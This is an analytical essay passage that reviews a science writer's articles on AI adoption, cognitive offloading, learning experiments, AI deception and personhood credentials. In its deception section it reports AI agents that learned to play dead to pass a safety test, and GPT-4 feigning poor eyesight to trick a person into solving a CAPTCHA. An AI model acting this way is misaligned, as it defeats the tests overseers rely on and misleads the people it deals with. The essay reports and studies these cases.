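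Pomeroy's other source for personal use is sturdier, a survey of American adults by three economists, and later figures bear it out. The table sets his numbers beside more recent ones from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, Census data that Fortune reported in December 2026, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

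| Measure | In Pomeroy's article | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who use generative AI | Nearly 40% of those aged 18–64, late 2024 | 62%, May 2026 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab) |
| Workers who use AI daily | 9%, late 2024 | 16%, third quarter of 2026 (Gallup) |
| US firms that use AI | Falling since June 2025 | About 25%, late 2026 (Census Bureau) |
| Effect on company profits | "Lackluster", mid-2025 | Some effect at 37%, unchanged (McKinsey) |

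The surveys word their questions differently, so the rows are only rough comparisons, but personal use clearly kept growing, as Pomeroy expected. Corporate use grew too, from about 18% of firms at the end of 2025 to about a quarter a year later, so that plateau was brief if it existed at all. The plateau in profits has lasted. Firms had expected their AI use to rise across the economy, and EIG, a Washington research group, found that their predictions of their own use six months ahead had been quite accurate.

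Pomeroy thought AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, would change that. Big Think's subtitle for the article mentions a surge in "agentic use", but the text describes agents as being in the early stages of implementation. Much of his case for them comes from Alexander Sukharevsky, who leads McKinsey's AI arm and compared agents to "an infinite army of interns". McKinsey sells agents, which Pomeroy discloses only near the end.

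A year later agents were spreading, but unevenly. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* reports that the top tenth of its business customers generate 8.3 times as much AI output per user as typical firms. OpenAI has an obvious interest in telling the other firms they are falling behind. But executives gave a similar account in *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), saying that most companies had bought AI tools for their workers and hadn't yet figured out what to do next.

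## Which risks from AI the articles take seriously

In October 2025, Pomeroy welcomed the growth in personal use of AI, but earlier that year he had written about a possible downside. His article on AI and critical thinking concerns cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool, such as a shopping list or a phone that stores numbers. The article reports the work of Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School, who fears that people are now offloading their reasoning as well as their memory.

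Gerlich has used the term "cognitive offloading" in two ways. The definition in his paper, which Educators Technology's *Cognitive Offloading and AI* (2026) quotes, covers notes and calculators as well as AI, and gives the purpose as "to reduce cognitive load". In PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025), he describes people who delegate tasks to AI "rather than engaging in deep analytical reasoning". Offloading in the first sense can be good or bad, but in the second sense it is harmful by definition, because it means skipping the thinking.

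### Gerlich's survey

Gerlich surveyed 666 people in the UK about how much they used AI tools and how much mental work they offloaded. To measure critical thinking, he drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, which is built around everyday problems, and on questions by the education researcher Patrick Terenzini that ask people to rate their own skills.

The correlations he found were large. On a scale from −1 to 1, AI use and critical thinking correlated at −0.68, AI use and offloading at 0.72, and offloading and critical thinking at −0.75. Psychologists more often find correlations of around 0.2 or 0.3 between two different traits. The method may explain some of the strength, since people who rate themselves on several related questions in one sitting tend to give consistent answers.

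Gerlich's explanation is that using AI leads people to offload, and offloading weakens their thinking. If so, most of the link between AI use and critical thinking should disappear among people who offload equally. His three correlations are enough for a rough check:

$$\frac{-0.68 - (0.72)(-0.75)}{\sqrt{(1-0.72^2)(1-0.75^2)}} \approx -0.3$$

Most of the link between AI use and critical thinking disappears once offloading is held constant. AI use on its own accounts for about 46% of the variation in critical thinking, but only about 9% of the variation that remains after that adjustment. The result would be the same if the causes ran the other way. People who dislike hard thinking may offload whatever they can, and AI is the handiest tool for it.

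Age is another complication, because the youngest participants used AI the most and had the lowest scores. Young people might score lower for reasons unrelated to chatbots, such as having had less schooling, and might use AI more simply because they are young. Pooling all ages would then produce a correlation between AI use and lower scores even if AI made no difference at any given age. According to Built In, participants with more education also had better critical thinking skills, regardless of how much they used AI.

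Gerlich also ran regressions, which can compare people of similar age and education, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can pick up relationships that aren't straight lines. Neither can adjust for something he didn't measure, such as how much a person enjoys difficult problems. Because he surveyed everyone only once, he couldn't tell whether the AI use or the weak thinking came first. Finding out would take an experiment or a study that follows the same people for years.

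The warnings in Pomeroy's article are mostly Gerlich's. Gerlich told Big Think that people could use the mental effort they save for something innovative, but too often "they channel these resources into passive consumption". His correlations are not evidence for or against this. The scientists in the 2026 survey by Codreanu and colleagues said they put most of the time AI saved them back into research, though scientists are not typical.

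Pomeroy himself may be more skeptical of this kind of worry. His Big Think author page also lists an article on banning phones in schools, whose subtitle compares the "anti-phone fervor" to past moral panics. But that isn't enough to assume he thinks the same about AI.

### Students who use ChatGPT

In 2023 Pomeroy was relaxed about handing work to a machine. In his article on student essays, he would let students use ChatGPT once they can write, much as they use calculators once they can do arithmetic. The comparison comes from the study he was reporting, *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays*, by Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023) at the University of Passau in Germany, who also tell teachers to reinvent homework.

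Researchers collected 90 essays that high-school students had posted on an online forum, and had two versions of ChatGPT write on the same topics. 111 teachers graded the 270 essays on a scale from 0 to 6. The students averaged 3.69, ChatGPT-3.5 averaged 4.36 and ChatGPT-4 averaged 4.68. The students used the forum to get feedback from native English speakers, so the marks for language probably favoured ChatGPT. Even so, ChatGPT could clearly write a decent school essay by 2023.

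A school sets essays so that students practise making an argument, not because it needs the essays. The better ChatGPT writes, the more tempting it is to skip that practice, and the teachers' grades can't show whether students who skip it lose anything.

Gerlich lists calculators among his examples of offloading, so the two articles describe the same act. The articles are compatible if people can stop using a skill they have learned without losing it. The rule in the 2023 article protects students while they learn, but Gerlich also worries about adults who learned to think before ChatGPT existed and may now be getting out of practice. It is also hard to say when a student "can write", because people keep working out what they think by trying to write it down, whereas long division has an end point.

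### What experiments have found

Experiments give good support to the idea of learning first. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students GPT-4 to use while practising maths. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI. They didn't notice that they had learned less, which is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask people to judge their own thinking.

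Adults can have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) of Anthropic had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who used the assistant saved little time and averaged 50% on a quiz right afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked alone. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who let it write the code. Anthropic sells AI for programming, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

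A third group of students in Turkey had a version of GPT-4 that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. They did 127% better during practice and about as well as the others on the exam. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result at Harvard. The study's 194 physics students took one lesson in class and another from a carefully designed AI tutor, and learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. So a rule that students should wait until they can do something before using AI would be too strict, because AI can teach the skill as long as it doesn't do the exercise for them.

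Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab recorded students' brain activity while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with Google or with neither. According to StarTalk's *Your Brain on ChatGPT with Nataliya Kosmyna*, the ChatGPT group showed the least connectivity between brain regions. Some of the students later swapped methods, which tested whether order mattered. Those who switched from writing unaided to using ChatGPT remembered their essays better than those who switched the other way, which fits Pomeroy's rule. But only 18 people took part in the swap, and lower connectivity while ChatGPT does the writing doesn't mean that anyone's brain has been harmed.

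None of these experiments shows whether people lose a skill they already have. The best evidence on that comes from medicine, and it favours Gerlich. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. When working without the AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so some other change at the clinics may explain the drop. The AI was also an image detector, so the study provides little direct evidence about chatbots. Still, the doctors may have lost some of their skill even though they had learned it thoroughly before they got the tool.

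### AI that deceives people

An AI may well learn to deceive if deception is a good way to complete the task developers train it on, according to the quotation in the subtitle of Pomeroy's 2024 article on deceptive AI. This danger doesn't depend on the user's laziness or on the AI wanting to harm anyone.

The article draws on *AI Deception* (2023), a survey in which Peter Park and colleagues collected examples of deception by AI. In one example, researchers used a safety test to eliminate AI agents that copied themselves too quickly, and the agents learned to play dead during the test. Repeating such a test breeds agents that pass it, because it removes only the fast copiers that give themselves away. Other examples are less alarming. The poker program Pluribus bluffed people into folding, which is a normal part of the game.

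In a case closer to ordinary life, GPT-4 tricked a person into solving a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, by pretending to be someone with poor eyesight. If a chatbot can do this, websites need another way to check that a visitor is human.

### Proving that a user is human

Pomeroy's article on personhood credentials, published by Freethink in 2024, begins with nostalgia for the internet of the 1990s and calls what replaced it "cheap, synthetic, and untrustworthy". He considers the theory that the internet is "dead", populated mainly by bots talking to each other, "no longer so implausible". As evidence, he cites a report by the security company Imperva that bots generate almost half of internet traffic. But much of that traffic comes from programs doing routine jobs such as indexing pages for search engines, so the figure doesn't show that bots write half of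 what people read.

The article reports a proposal by researchers from universities and companies including Harvard, MIT, OpenAI and Microsoft. Each person would prove their identity once to an issuer, such as a government office, with a passport or a scan of the iris, palm or fingerprint. The person's device would hold a secret number called a private key, and the issuer would add the matching public key to a list. To enter a website, the user would prove that their private key matches a public key on the list, without revealing which one.

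Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof. One standard version starts with a private key $x$ and a public key $y = g^x$, in a number system where nobody can feasibly work back from $y$ to $x$. The user picks a random number $r$ and sends $t = g^r$. The website replies with a random number $c$, and she answers with $s = r + cx$. The website then checks that

$$g^s = t \cdot y^c$$

Someone who didn't know $x$ could pass only by guessing $c$ in advance. Because $r$ is random and secret, $s$ reveals nothing about $x$ to the website.

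So far the website can still tell which public key is hers. To hide it, she can go through the same steps for every key on the list and fake all but her own. Faking is easy for anyone who can choose $c$ beforehand. The website fixes only the total of all the $c$'s, so she can choose all but the last, and the website can't tell which exchange was real.

Pomeroy leaves out a necessary part of the proposal. With only this proof, one person could open a thousand accounts. The original proposal, *Personhood credentials* (Adler and colleagues, 2024), therefore gives each user a separate pseudonym for each website, which stays the same whenever she returns. A website can then limit her to one account, but the owners of two websites can't tell by comparing records that they share a user.

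Pomeroy spends much of the article on the drawbacks of the credentials. Whoever issues them would have a lot of power, and a repressive government that was the only issuer could keep its critics off the internet. Competing issuers would be safer, but people could then collect several credentials and sell the spares to bot operators. Issuers could prevent that by sharing a database of identities, but this would put everyone's privacy at risk. Adler and colleagues suggest a compromise in which issuers share only how many credentials each person has, up to a limit. With a limit of three, a firm with 50 employees could run 150 false accounts on a website. Those accounts would be a nuisance, but bot operators can run far more now.

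Pomeroy also worries about people who can't get a credential or don't want one, and about hackers and careless issuers. Sean McGregor, a co-author of the proposal, told him that "the technological issues are solved". Two other co-authors were more cautious in MIT News, calling for research on different ways to build the system and on its wider effects before anyone settles the rules. Pomeroy's doubts seem justified, since a sound proof doesn't guarantee that a government office will implement it properly.

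His example of a working system is World ID, from a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The company scans people's irises and pays them in its own cryptocurrency. More than six million people had signed up by the time of the article, but authorities in several countries, including Kenya and Spain, had ordered it to stop over privacy concerns. OpenAI makes some of the tools that make bots harder to detect, and Altman stood to gain from selling a way to counter them. Pomeroy mentions Altman's two roles and OpenAI's part in the proposal, but doesn't remark on this conflict of interest.

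The idea's main weakness has since become clearer. A credential proves that a person enrolled, but not who or what is using the account now, because someone can hand it to an AI agent. DiResta begins *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* with MJ Rathbun, an AI agent that wrote an angry blog post after a software project rejected its code. She wants to know whether an accountable person is behind such an agent. A credential could help with that, even on an internet where many legitimate visitors are machines.

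Pomeroy ends by leaving the choice to people on the internet, but one person's choice counts for little. If banks and social networks all demand a credential, anyone who refuses one has to go without their services, and if none of them do, having one is useless.

### Extinction and the Great Filter

In *12 Possible Reasons We Haven't Found Aliens*, which Space.com reprinted from RealClearScience, Pomeroy lists answers to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such an old and large galaxy shows no sign of other civilisations. One is that intelligent life destroys itself with weapons, pollution or manufactured disease. He doesn't mention AI there. No known article of his discusses AI as an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future) or as the Great Filter (a supposed barrier that stops almost all life from becoming a visible civilisation), so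 his view on either is unknown.
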